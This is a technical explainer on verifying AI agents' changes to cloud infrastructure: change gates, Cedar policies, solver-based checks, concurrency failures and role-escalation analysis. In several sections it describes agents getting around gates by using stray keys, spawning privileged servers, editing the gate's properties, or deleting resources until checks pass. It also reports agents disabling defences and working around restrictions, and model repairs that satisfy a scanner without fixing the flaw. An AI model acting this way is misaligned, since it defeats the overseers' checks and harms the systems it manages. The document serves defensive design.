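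The prototype works only on switches that run P4. A cloud customer can't install such checks, because the switches belong to the provider. Customers can test their own networks from outside, as AWS's Network Scanning does, but such a scan finds an open port only after it has opened.

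## How are such checks placed in front of AI agents?

The tools described so far examine a configuration regardless of who wrote it, so they can also check changes made by an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. Some of those tools can alter infrastructure, for example by editing a firewall rule or attaching an access policy to a bucket. The model may misread its instructions, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads (prompt injection). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore advises engineers to treat the model as untrusted and to control its tool calls from outside.

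### The agent's permissions and the agent's proposals

An agent calls the management interface under an identity, usually a role, and the policies that apply to the role determine which calls succeed. Zelkova can prove limits on what those policies allow, for example that none of them lets the role delete a bucket. These limits hold whatever the model writes.

Such a limit is often too coarse. Suppose the agent maintains the network in the running example, so its role may edit route tables. Whether a new route is harmless depends on the firewall rules, the gateways and which servers have public addresses, and an access policy can't account for all of that. Engineers can instead have a tool compute the configuration the agent's edit would produce and prove that the internet still can't reach the databases.

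An agent's role still needs limits even when the resulting configuration is checked, because some harmful actions change no configuration. For example, an agent whose role can read the backups can copy them into an email without changing any route, firewall rule or policy.

### The change gate

S3's BlockPublicPolicy setting is a change gate for a single property. A gate for an agent can cover a longer list of properties:

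1. The agent reads the current configuration and writes a proposal, which it has no power to apply.
2. A separate program works out the resulting configuration and checks it with tools such as Zelkova, Tiros or Batfish.
3. If every property holds, that program applies exactly the version it checked. If one fails, it returns the counterexample, and the agent can try again.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey the use of such agents in network and cloud operations. They define each level of autonomy by three sets,

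A = (tools for reading, tools for writing, gates),

and require that the agent be unable to bypass the gates. They also separate the power to propose a change from the power to execute it.

This separation fails if the agent holds any credential that can apply changes directly. If the gate refuses a proposal and a working access key is in a file on the same machine, the agent may use the key just to finish its task, without any bad intent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities or disabled security defences when something blocked them, sometimes without any malicious instructions.

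An agent can also bypass the gate in less obvious ways than using a stray key. If it can start a server and give it a powerful role, it can use that role's permissions through the server. If it can edit the list of properties the gate checks, or switch the gate off, it can remove the limit before making the change. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving the agent short-lived identities that carry only the permissions for one task, instead of letting it inherit all of its user's permissions.

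Whether an agent can bypass the check depends partly on access policies, so verification tools can help find a bypass. An engineer can compare the permissions of the agent's role with a boundary policy that allows only reading the configuration and submitting proposals. If the role can do anything else, the solver will find an example of a request that the boundary policy doesn't allow. The comparison has to combine all the policies that affect the role, and it won't find a password left in a log file.

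A second AI agent would be a weak substitute for a formal check. Companies often require two people to approve a sensitive change, assuming the two will make different mistakes. Gekker and colleagues point out that two models with similar training are likely to share blind spots, and that the same malicious text may mislead both. They consider human review, hardware limits and formal verification more independent than a second model.

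### A partner asks for data

Suppose the bucket in the running example also holds monthly sales reports, in files whose names begin with "reports/". An engineer asks the agent to give a partner company, whose AWS account is 444455556666, access to the sales data. Before the agent starts, the engineer gives the gate three properties:

- The bucket's policy must stay within an upper limit, L. Anyone may read the images, the database server may do anything, and the partner's account may read files whose names begin with "reports/".
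- The policy must let the partner's account read those files. Without this lower limit, the agent could pass the gate by proposing nothing.
- No machine on the internet can open a connection to a database server.

The agent's first proposal lets the partner's account read "\*", which matches every file in the bucket. The agent opens port 3306 to any address so that the partner can also query the live database. It also adds the missing route to the internet gateway and gives one database server a public address.

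The gate checks the new bucket policy, N, by looking for a request that satisfies N ∧ ¬L. The solver finds

p = an employee of the partner, a = read, r = "backups/monday".

The new statement allows this request. The upper limit doesn't, because the file is neither an image nor a report and the employee isn't the database server. The reachability check also fails, and its counterexample is a TCP packet from port 40000 at 198.51.100.7 to port 3306 at the server's new public address. The gate refuses the whole proposal and returns both counterexamples.

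In its second proposal, the agent replaces "\*" with "reports/\*" and drops the network changes. It lets the database server write a nightly copy of the sales table to a file in "reports/" instead of opening the database. Every statement in the new policy falls within one part of L, so N ∧ ¬L has no solution. The partner can read the reports, so the lower limit is met too. The network is unchanged, so the earlier proof about the databases still holds, and the gate applies the change.

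If the engineer had written the upper limit as "the partner may read anything", the first bucket policy would have passed.

### Checking each tool call with Cedar

Agents also use tools that AWS's own permission system doesn't cover, such as a company's ticketing system or refund service. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of AWS's platform for running agents, limits calls to these tools with policies written in Cedar. It became generally available in thirteen Regions on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

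A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway passes the caller's identity, the tool's name and the arguments to a policy engine. The engine checks these against the company's policies, using the same evaluation rules as AWS's ordinary access policies. It refuses the call unless a policy permits it, and a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit", regardless of their order.

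For the website in the running example, with the names slightly simplified, two policies might be

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProposeChange", resource)
when { context.input.project == "website" };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { context.input has port && context.input.port == 3306 };
```

The agent can propose changes to the website project. It can't call a tool that deletes buckets, because no "permit" covers that tool. A proposal to open port 3306 matches both policies, so the engine refuses it.

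These policies check a call's arguments, not its effect. If the tool also accepts a range of ports in a separate argument, a proposal to open ports 3000 to 4000 gets past the "forbid" even though it opens the database port. A reachability check on the resulting configuration would catch this. Cedar is faster and simpler to run on every call, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

What a check can guarantee also depends on where its inputs come from. AWS gives the example of a rule that grants a discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, but the quantity comes from the model's own call. The gateway can check that the quantity is at least 50, but the tool has to check that it matches the real order.

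When the agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out any that the policies never allow. This mainly saves the agent some useless attempts, because the engine would refuse those calls anyway, though AWS describes it as eliminating a whole class of risk.

Cedar has no loops and no memory, so the same request always gets the same answer. According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar therefore can't express rules about a series of actions, but AWS's newer language Dogwood can.

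### Analysing the policies

Cedar's simplicity makes it possible to translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver, as Zelkova does for AWS's access policies. When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set. AWS gives examples of what the analysis finds:

| Policies | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Permit a refund if the customer's tier is gold and the customer's tier is platinum | Permits nothing; the author probably meant "or" |
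| Permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is platinum | Permits every discount |
| Permit refunds under $100 to gold customers; forbid refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers | The "permit" has no effect |
| Change "no discount on limited editions" to "no discount on limited editions above 200 items" | More permissive than before |

The last edit narrows the exception by adding a condition, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

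AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows the opposite mistake. A photo-sharing site lets users view their own photos and any public image. Someone tidies this rule by splitting it into three policies, one of which forbids access to private files. The comparison shows that the new set is less permissive, because that policy stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the restriction into the policy on public images makes the two versions equivalent.

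By default, AgentCore refuses to create a policy if the analysis reports any problem. AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* also lists a setting that creates the policy despite the findings. A gateway can also record its decisions without enforcing them, which is useful for trying out a policy but doesn't limit the agent. The agent must therefore not be able to change these settings either.

### Policies that start as plain English

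Administrators can also describe their rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. AgentCore then checks that the policy refers only to tools and parameters that exist, and runs the analysis to find policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The model uses any errors found to guide its next attempt.

Only part of the route from an English rule to an enforced decision has a proof behind it:

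| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The Cedar policy means what the administrator wrote in English | The model's translation, which the automatic checks test only for certain errors |
| The formula means the same as the Cedar policy | Proof in Lean |
| The solver's answer about the formula is right | The SMT solver |
| The program that decides each call behaves like the model of Cedar in Lean | Testing |
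| The tool does what its description promises | Nothing in Cedar |

The Lean proof is valuable because it covers every policy and both possible results. If the analysis reports that a property holds, no request violates it, and if it reports a violation, a violating request exists. AWS also says the results exactly match how policies behave in production, but that claim is based on testing, because the Lean proof doesn't cover the production program.

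The first step, in which the model translates an administrator's words into a policy, is unproved and the most likely to go wrong. Suppose an administrator writes "agents may refund up to $100" and the model produces a policy with a limit of $1,000. The policy passes every check because the parameter exists, the policy allows some refunds and refuses others, and it conflicts with nothing. The solver can then prove facts about the wrong limit. AWS says that the checks significantly improve the model's translations but gives no figures. An administrator can catch this kind of error by reading the policy, which is easier in Cedar than in most languages, or by trying a $500 refund in log-only mode.

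### Language models that learn from counterexamples

A refused proposal is useful only if the agent can correct it. Early evidence comes from *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which paired GPT-4 with verification tools. In one task, GPT-4 translated a Cisco router's configuration into the language of another manufacturer, Juniper. Batfish checked for syntax errors, and Campion, which compares two router configurations, checked for differences in behaviour. A script turned each finding into an English sentence and passed it to GPT-4, which tried again. The original file served as the specification, so nobody had to write one.

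GPT-4 needed 20 automatic prompts and 2 from a human before the tools found no more errors. In a second task, it needed 12 automatic prompts and 2 human ones to configure seven routers so that a customer could reach several internet providers but the providers couldn't reach one another through the customer's network. Mondal and colleagues call the ratio of automatic to human prompts "leverage". It was 10 in the first task and 6 in the second, but each figure comes from a single task. They had no API access to GPT-4, so they copied the prompts across by hand.

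In one study, GPT-4 switched back and forth between wrong strategies when it was given the goal for the whole network and then a packet that violated it. It did better when each router had its own rule and the feedback identified errors in a particular filter.

Even then, one mistake remained in a filter that was supposed to drop any route carrying at least one of four labels. GPT-4 wrote it to drop only routes carrying all four. Batfish produced an example of a route with one label that got through, but GPT-4 didn't correct the filter until a human explained how to separate the conditions. Repairs also brought back old errors, so the tools had to check the whole file after every attempt.

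Models have improved a great deal since then, and later systems run the loop without manual copying. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), a program builds the target network in software containers, applies the model's configuration, and returns a pass or fail result with a report. For example, if two routers haven't connected, the next prompt contains the missing neighbour definition. The loop stops at the first configuration that passes. The program tests reachability between selected machines, so a pass is weaker evidence than a proof about all packets.

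A loop of this kind produces whatever the check accepts, so a narrow check can reward a poor repair. *TerraProbe* (2026) measured this on Terraform files, which describe cloud resources in text that the Terraform program then builds. A scanner called Checkov had flagged a problem in each file, and a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, tried to fix it. The researchers then applied several tests to the 96 repairs:

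| Test | Repairs that passed |
| --- | --- |
| The scanner no longer reports the original problem | 83.3% |
| Terraform can work out a plan for building the resources | 39.6% |
| The scanner reports no problems anywhere in the file | 10.4% |

The last figure probably makes the model look worse than it was, because some of the remaining problems may have been in the files before the repair. The drop from 83% to 40% is more worrying, because a gate that checked only for the original problem would have approved many repairs that Terraform couldn't plan.

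A stronger model can also make a convincing but irrelevant change. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Checkov reports that a server's disks are not encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds by turning off the server's public address. A reviewer might well take this for a security improvement, but the disks are still unencrypted, and anyone who used the public address may have lost access. Rerunning the same rule would show that the repair failed, but detecting the lost access requires comparing the new configuration with the old one.

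### Can a language model do the verifier's job?

Some engineers hope to use AI models to analyse networks that are too large for existing tools. *ROUTINGBENCH* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on artificial data-centre networks. Each question gives a source, a destination and one or more configuration changes. The model must list the routers the traffic passes through before and after the changes, and its answer counts as correct only if both paths are exactly right. Batfish supplied the correct answers for networks of up to about 8,000 routers. For larger ones, the researchers built configurations whose effects they could work out directly.

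GPT-5.4 was tested with three ways of getting the information. With every configuration file in the prompt, it ran out of space at about 500 routers. When it could request individual files, it reached about 3,100 routers. The third method gave it 14 "skills", which are short instructions combined with search tools. One, for example, finds the preference a given router assigns to a given prefix and returns only the relevant lines. With these skills, it could analyse networks of 50,000 routers within the one-hour limit.

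| Questions for GPT-5.4 with skills | Smallest network | Largest network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One change in one data centre | 100% correct (20 routers) | About 99% (50,000 routers) |
| Several changes that affect the same traffic | 99.5% (20 routers) | 79.0% (50,000 routers) |
| Traffic between two data centres | 96.2% (48 routers) | 73.5% (100,400 routers) |

The paper's headline figure of 99.5% averages the first kind of question over all network sizes. Llama 3.3 had the lowest average of the six models tested with skills, at 73.3%. When several protocols affected the same traffic, GPT-5.4 often accounted for one change and ignored another. On long paths it sometimes skipped the analysis of individual routers and assumed a default next step. Ding and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 200 questions about a real network. It correctly answered 92% of those within a data centre and 73% of those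 between data centres.

The case for using a model here depends on how badly the alternatives scale. In the same paper, Batfish took over an hour on a network of 3,000 routers and ran out of memory at 8,000, on a server with a terabyte of it. But in tests by Brown and colleagues, Batfish needed only minutes for a real data centre of similar size, and Hoyan can simulate a larger network than the one that exhausted Batfish's memory. So the limit depends heavily on the network's design and on the tool, and the benchmark compares the model with only one tool.

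Even a model with 99.5% accuracy doesn't prove that its answers are right. If engineers made a hundred changes a week and asked it one question about each, it would give about one wrong answer every two weeks, or 27 a week at 73% accuracy. Each answer also covers only one flow of traffic, whereas a statement such as "the internet can't reach the databases" covers every packet, and the method doesn't search for exceptions. A model could still help by predicting the effects of a change before the agent submits it, or by warning engineers about changes in a network that no verifier can handle. It can't replace the gate, which exists because the model's judgement may be wrong.

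### Should an agent have to prove that its plan is safe?

AWS argues for checks outside the agent because the alternatives are unsatisfactory. An injected instruction can override the instructions in the prompt. A fixed workflow is safer but gives up the flexibility that made the agent useful. People who have to approve every step soon start approving without reading. AWS sells a product that provides such checks, but its argument doesn't depend on the product. Gekker and colleagues, from several other organisations, make the same point about tired reviewers.

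In *Guardians of the Agents*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposes checking an agent's actions earlier than AgentCore does. The model would write its whole plan as a small program, which would be verified before it runs. A gateway that examines each call as it arrives may stop an agent halfway, after it has done some damage.

One of his examples shows how easily such a plan can meet its specification and still do harm. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent's plan deletes "\*.txt", which is shorter. The specification requires that

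foo.txt ∉ files ∧ bar.txt ∉ files

after the plan has run. The plan satisfies this, and every other text file is gone too. Meijer adds a frame condition, which requires everything outside the request to stay as it was, and the plan then fails. Hoyan's default requirement that all other routes stay the same is a frame condition too.

In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) reduces the check to set inclusion. The business rules define a set of permitted actions, the plan defines the set of actions it might take, and a solver searches for an action in the second set that is missing from the first. Zelkova runs the same test on two access policies. Meijer would refuse any plan that the solver can't prove safe, because a model can now easily write another.

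That is a good argument when refusals do little harm, as in the partner example, where the agent needed one more attempt. It is weaker during an outage, when a timeout delays the repair and a rewritten change may time out too. Meijer acknowledges that his method also requires a company to write its business rules in logic first. Most companies have never done this for their networks, let alone for everything else an agent might do.

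*AI Security Priorities* takes a more moderate position. It reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of work in AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. The paper suggests, for example, a network with a proven upper limit on how much data an agent can send out. It predicts that models that write code will make proofs much less work to produce, so that engineers can verify infrastructure they now leave unverified. It also states that verification can't eliminate all risks. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell agent security.

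Bilal and colleagues examined how much evidence supports agents at each level of autonomy. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations. They warn that a network verifier's record can justify using it as a gate, but does not show that any agent has worked successfully behind that gate. The warning applies to the evidence in this section. The studies of Terraform and router configurations measure whether models can write acceptable files, and AWS's documents explain how AgentCore works, but none of them reports how often a gate stopped a harmful change by an agent in a live system. A sound gate guarantees only the properties it checks, and only for the behaviour covered by its model.

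Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, describe a more basic problem. Existing policy tools work on structured data, in which every field has a fixed meaning, but agents receive their goals in ordinary language and often pass ordinary language to their tools. For example, an agent might read "clean up old records" and call a deletion tool with a wildcard. Steinder and Franke write that "no formal decidable policy language yet exists" for such text. A policy language is decidable if a program can always work out whether a rule applies. Current products often use another language model to judge the text, which brings back the uncertainty that the check was supposed to remove.

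For cloud configurations, this objection is only partly right. A firewall rule, route or access policy is structured data however the agent arrived at it, so the solver can check it without reading the conversation. Engineers can keep an agent's actions checkable in this way by giving it tools with typed arguments, such as a port number and an address range, instead of a tool that runs any command the model writes. Checking such a command would require predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which no method can do for all programs.

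But this precaution does not resolve the wildcard example. A policy can refuse every deletion that uses a wildcard, or require a person to approve it, and a solver can prove that no such call gets through. Neither Cedar nor Zelkova can determine whether the person who wrote "clean up old records" wanted those particular records deleted, because the configuration does not record what that person intended.

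## If every single change passes, is the whole sequence safe?

An agent that maintains a network may make a thousand changes in a month. Even if a change gate approves every change, the engineer in charge wants to know that the property still holds after the last one.

The usual argument is mathematical induction. Let s₀ be the configuration at the start, sᵢ the configuration after i approved changes, and P the property. Suppose that

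P(s₀) holds, and the gate admits a change from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ only if P(sᵢ₊₁) holds.

Then P(sₙ) holds for every n, whether the agent is careful, confused or under an attacker's control. This makes a gate attractive, because nobody has to predict what the agent will try.

The argument needs four conditions:

- Every write to the configuration passes through the gate.
- The gate handles one change at a time, and finishes both the check and the write before it starts the next check.
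- The gate's model correctly predicts what each change does.
- The agent cannot edit the properties or the gate.

A gate that checks the complete live configuration every time can recover from some lapses, because its next check will expose an earlier mistake. A gate that checks only the part affected by a change, as VeriFlow and NetPlumber do for speed, relies much more on the inductive assumption that the previous configuration was safe. If an error gets into another part of the network, later checks may never cover it.

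*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) writes out the induction for a group of AI agents that repair failing cloud services. The property is that the system never gets worse than it was when the agents found the failure. Severity is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. The repair agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity has risen, a second agent restores the recorded state; otherwise the changes stay. Either way, severity ends no higher than it began, so by induction it never exceeds its starting value.

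The proof covers only the states between these groups of commands. In one of their examples, taking a machine out of service raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. In another, a faulty program image raises it from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Users experience these temporary increases. STRATUS tests a change on the live system, so it doesn't need an accurate model, but some harm can happen before the check. It also depends on a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is difficult when commands affect outside systems, and no undo can retrieve data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

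### Permissions that only shrink, and permissions that creep

For access policies, the induction takes a simpler form. If P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ are successive versions of a policy and each is less-or-equally permissive than the one before, then

Pₙ ⇒ Pₙ₋₁ ⇒ … ⇒ P₁ ⇒ P₀,

so the last version allows nothing that the first did not. A gate that runs AWS's check for new access on every edit therefore guarantees this without storing the original policy.

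In practice, such a gate would refuse every useful new permission. Allowing small increases would let some of them through, but the guarantee would weaken with every change. If each edit may add up to k addresses, n edits may add up to nk. Suppose the gate automatically approves any edit that admits at most 65,536 new internet addresses, the size of one /16 range. After 256 edits, a policy that began with no addresses could admit a whole /8 range, and after 65,536 it could admit the entire IPv4 internet. An agent that made one edit a minute could get there in about six and a half weeks, and the gate would approve every edit.

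A fixed limit prevents this. The counting method of D'Antoni and colleagues would reject the 257th edit because it compares the total with a limit of 2²⁴ addresses, regardless of how the policy got there. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed limit for agents that change after someone has authorised them. It acknowledges that a high limit weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work, and it does not measure how often authority drifts in real systems.

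### A write that skips the gate

Suppose the gate in the running example enforces the property that no machine on the internet can connect to a database server. During an outage, an engineer bypasses the gate, adds a route from the database subnet to the internet gateway and gives one database server a public address. The property still holds, because the firewall allows connections only from the web servers.

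A week later, the agent proposes to open port 3306 to any address so that a reporting tool in a branch office can connect through a private link. The gate builds its model from the company's configuration files, which don't include the route or the public address. In that model the internet still can't reach the database, so the gate approves the change, which exposes the server. Either the engineer's edit or the agent's would have been harmless alone.

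Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its model took unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, the model had in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Two checks of the same snapshot

Suppose the company's office connects to its cloud network through a north link and a south link, and at least one must stay up. Two agents are trying to save money, and each finds a link that looks redundant.

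| Step | Links up at that moment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gate checks agent A's proposal to remove the north link | Both | Pass, because the south link remains |
| The gate checks agent B's proposal to remove the south link | Both | Pass, because the north link remains |
| The gate applies A's change | South only | The office is still connected |
| The gate applies B's change | None | The office is cut off |

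If the gate had applied A's change before checking B's, it would have refused B's. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) reduces the problem to two bits. Let x = 1 mean that someone has removed the north link and y = 1 that someone has removed the south link, so the property is ¬(x = 1 ∧ y = 1). One operation reads y and, if it is 0, sets x to 1. The other reads x and, if it is 0, sets y to 1. If the operations run one after the other, the final state is (1, 0) or (0, 1). If both read before either writes, the final state is (1, 1), which violates the property. Database researchers call this write skew.

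This problem predates AI agents. *A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes two of the programs that manage Microsoft's data centres. One tries to shut down a switch to upgrade its software while the other tries to shut down the neighbouring switch because it is corrupting packets. Each program treats the other switch as up, so together they would disconnect whole racks of servers. The paper's system, Statesman, lets programs only propose changes. It merges the proposals into one target state, checks that state against the network's invariants, and only then changes the network. Statesman ran in ten data centres for several months, and in the largest it resolved conflicts and checked the invariants in under 10 seconds.

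Without such merging, changes have to queue. Hoyan takes about ten minutes to simulate Alibaba's wide-area network, so it could check roughly 140 changes a day. That is enough for the hundred or so requests its operators make in a week, but a few dozen busy agents could submit more changes than it could check.

Another remedy is to repeat the check when the change is written. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a database that recorded 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as granting a role or deleting a file. Just before each write, another program changed the same record or a related one. In five of the eleven scripted situations, that change made the planned operation unsafe.

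| When the check happens | Unsafe writes | Harmless rival changes that blocked the write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the write, as a separate step | 45.5% | Not reported |
| In the same step: has the record's version number changed? | 0% | 80% |
| In the same step: do the declared safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0% |

The separate check was no better than no check, since 45.5% of the situations were unsafe. The researchers timed the rival's write to fall between the check and the change, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen by chance. Comparing version numbers is safe but blocks some changes unnecessarily, because a record's version also changes when someone adds an audit note. Checking the conditions themselves avoids this problem but only covers conditions that somebody has declared, and all five extra hazards outside those conditions got through.

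The version number must also come from the software that served the record, not from the agent. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the rival's change had moved the record to that number, so the unsafe write went ahead.

### When neither agent makes a mistake

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a subtler failure on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. A bad update had left three services running a faulty program image. Agent A had to find and repair all three. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of them, using whatever image that service was running.

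1. Agent A lists the services and finds the three faulty ones.
2. Agent B reads the image of the service it has to copy, which is still faulty.
3. Agent B creates the trial copy with that image.
4. Agent A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy ended up with the faulty image, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule against doing so would not have prevented this.

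The induction would not have helped with the property "no service runs the faulty image" either, because that property was false at the start. Repair agents usually begin work when something is already broken. A relational check that forbids any new service with the faulty image would have stopped agent B, provided someone had specified in the gate which image was faulty.

Databases avoid such mixtures by locking records or by making one party start again, but both methods work poorly for agents that think for minutes at a time. In ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, agents using locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents run one after another. Starting again was slower than running them in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens (units of text that a language model processes). With no coordination, only 13% of trials succeeded. Lyu and colleagues instead notify an agent when something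 it has read changes, and let it decide which of its actions to repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with success rates within 5% of those for taking turns. But it relies on the model's judgement, and a cheap model misjudged a notification in 5% of trials.

A gate can avoid most of this delay by holding a lock only during the check and the write, not while the agent plans. If the configuration has changed in the meantime, the gate checks the proposal against the current version.

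### Approved once, applied twice

The induction also assumes that the system applies each approved change once, and exactly as the gate checked it. Suppose the company allows at most ten web servers and has nine. The gate approves an agent's request to add one. The cloud adds it, but the reply gets lost, so the agent sends the request again and the cloud adds an eleventh server.

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, designed a system to prevent this and two related failures. Two tasks may present the same permission at the same moment, and each may pass a separate check. An agent may also get approval to shut down a test machine and then put a production database in its place. KedgeFlow works as follows:

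1. A trusted controller checks the proposal and signs a grant for that exact action, target and set of parameters. The grant refers to a single-use allowance in a shared store.
2. The agent presents the grant to a gateway, which compares it with the request. The gateway then marks the allowance as used, in one indivisible operation.
3. The gateway confirms that the policy is still current and sends the request, using credentials that the agent never holds.
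4. The target applies the change only if a stated condition still holds, for example that the machine's record has the expected version.
5. If the reply gets lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance stays used.

He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim each allowance, because a claim succeeds only if the allowance is unused, and the same operation marks it as used. They also prove that every request the gateway sends matches a grant, a claim and a later authorisation, even if an attacker controls the agent. Both results assume that the controller is trustworthy, that nobody restores the store from an old backup, and that no other route to the target exists.

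In tests, 6,560 attempts to claim 82 allowances produced exactly one success for each allowance. When 32 calls presented the same grant at once, one change went through and the gateway refused the other 31. In the lost-reply test, when the target made the change but returned an error, the gateway refused the second call. It also refused requests with an altered target or parameters, without using up the allowance. These tests used scripted requests, not a language model, and ran on one computer with a simulated target. They show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would behave with a real cloud service or after a crash.

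The guarantee is "at most once", not "exactly once". If the gateway crashes after claiming the allowance but before sending the request, the allowance is used up even though nothing has changed. During an outage, that could delay a repair until somebody finds out what happened and issues a new grant.

KedgeFlow does not solve the two-link problem either. In He and Yu's example, a service has three machines and needs two. Two agents get approval to shut down different machines. Each stays within its own allowance, but only one machine is left running. Preventing this would take a shared reservation of the remaining capacity, which He and Yu leave for future work.

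### Two harmless policies

A gate's model can also be wrong because it looks at policies one at a time. In AWS, an identity can take on a role if its own policy allows this and the role's trust policy, which lists who may take on the role, admits it. Suppose the company approves two edits:

- The agent's policy now lets it take on any role whose name begins with "deploy-". No such role exists yet.
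- A new role, "deploy-network", may edit firewall rules. Its trust policy admits any identity in the company's account that has permission to take on the role. So far as its author knows, nobody has.

Each edit passes a check of the policy it changes. The first grants no access to anything that exists, and the second admits no outsiders. But together they let the agent rewrite the firewall. The order of the edits makes no difference, because neither check considers the other policy. AWS's check for new access has the same limit, because it considers only the policies submitted to it, according to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*.

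The analysis also has to follow chains of roles, as Tiros follows chains of remote logins. Joining up pairs of roles is not always enough, because a session can carry labels from one role to the next, so whether one role may become another can depend on who took on the first. Cook, Rungta and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in an Amazon patent, *Compositional reasoning techniques for role reachability analyses in identity systems*. Large organisations have tens of thousands of roles, so their method analyses each account separately and then combines the results.

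*Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Security Invariants, a system that applies this idea to all kinds of cloud resources. Amazon runs it on new AWS services before launch. It builds a graph whose nodes are resources and uses Zelkova to check whether the policies allow each possible connection between them. A second program then searches the graph for violations of a property.

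In one example, role R1 can become R2, R2 can become R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. No single permission lets R1 change its own powers, but together they let it make itself an administrator. Even a simple property may involve several resources. Amazon requires every storage bucket to record who uses it, and these records go into another bucket. If that bucket also had to keep records, it would need yet another bucket, and so on without end, so the property has to exempt buckets that hold only logs.

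The tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours by running many jobs in parallel. Amazon's developers marked 7.0% of its findings as not useful, mostly because another safeguard already removed the risk, and only 0.1% were errors by the tool. These percentages don't measure how many risks the tool missed. A job with about 647,000 resources took over four hours, so the tool suits a review before launch better than a blocking check that must finish within minutes.

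### An agent that can change the rules

A graph of existing roles can still miss an attack that creates a new one. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give the example of a secret bucket that only roles from department 1 may read. An administrator in department 2 can manage all of that department's roles except their own. An attacker who steals the administrator's credentials can

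1. create a new role in department 2;
2. give it full power over storage;
3. take on that role;
4. delete the bucket's policy, which was keeping department 2 out;
5. read the files.

Their program uses a solver to search for such sequences. For each number of steps k, it builds a formula that has a solution only if k actions can reach the target. It also tries to prove that if the last k steps were safe, the next one must be too, which would extend the result to sequences of any length. The search can't assume that every action only adds permissions, because an attacker may give up some access to gain more later. The program found attacks of up to five steps among hundreds of resources in under a minute, but it covers only the kinds of action that its authors have modelled.

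The same method can protect the gate. Its list of properties can include "no sequence of actions lets the agent edit this list, the gate or its own permissions". If the model covers the relevant actions, the gate will then reject a new role that would make such a sequence possible. But this property has to hold before the agent starts work, because an agent that can already carry out such a sequence can do so without submitting anything to the gate.

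## Which harmful changes pass every reachability and permission check?

Suppose a change gate in the running example enforces only the property that no machine on the internet can open a connection to a database server. If an agent proposes to delete the database servers, the gate correctly approves the change, because the property still holds when there are no database servers.

An empty network satisfies every property of the form "X must never reach Y", because no packet gets from X to Y. Likewise, an empty access policy stays within any upper limit on permissions, because it allows no requests.

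Removing a single rule can break an upper limit on access, because that rule may be the only thing blocking a path, but removing everything never does. An agent that keeps revising a refused proposal until the gate accepts it can therefore always succeed eventually by deleting the target of each counterexample.

### Lower limits and comparisons

A lower limit, such as "the web servers must still reach the database servers on port 3306", is the obvious remedy. But its wording matters, because logic treats a statement about every member of an empty group as true. The four readings of this sentence give different answers once the machines are gone:

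| Property | All database servers deleted | All web servers deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every web server reaches every database server | Holds | Holds |
| Some web server reaches every database server | Holds | Fails |
| Every web server reaches some database server | Fails | Holds |
| Some web server reaches some database server | Fails | Fails |

On a working network, a reachability check is strictest when it must hold for every machine, but that check passes automatically if the network has no machines. An engineer can prevent this by naming the machines in the check or by requiring a minimum number of them.

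A lower limit also protects only the connections that somebody listed. If an accounting program reads the database once a month and nobody listed that connection, the agent can remove the program's access and still pass the check. Relational checks, such as a Rela specification that preserves all other traffic, would report the loss because they cover every path that worked before, but the engineer has to declare each intentional removal.

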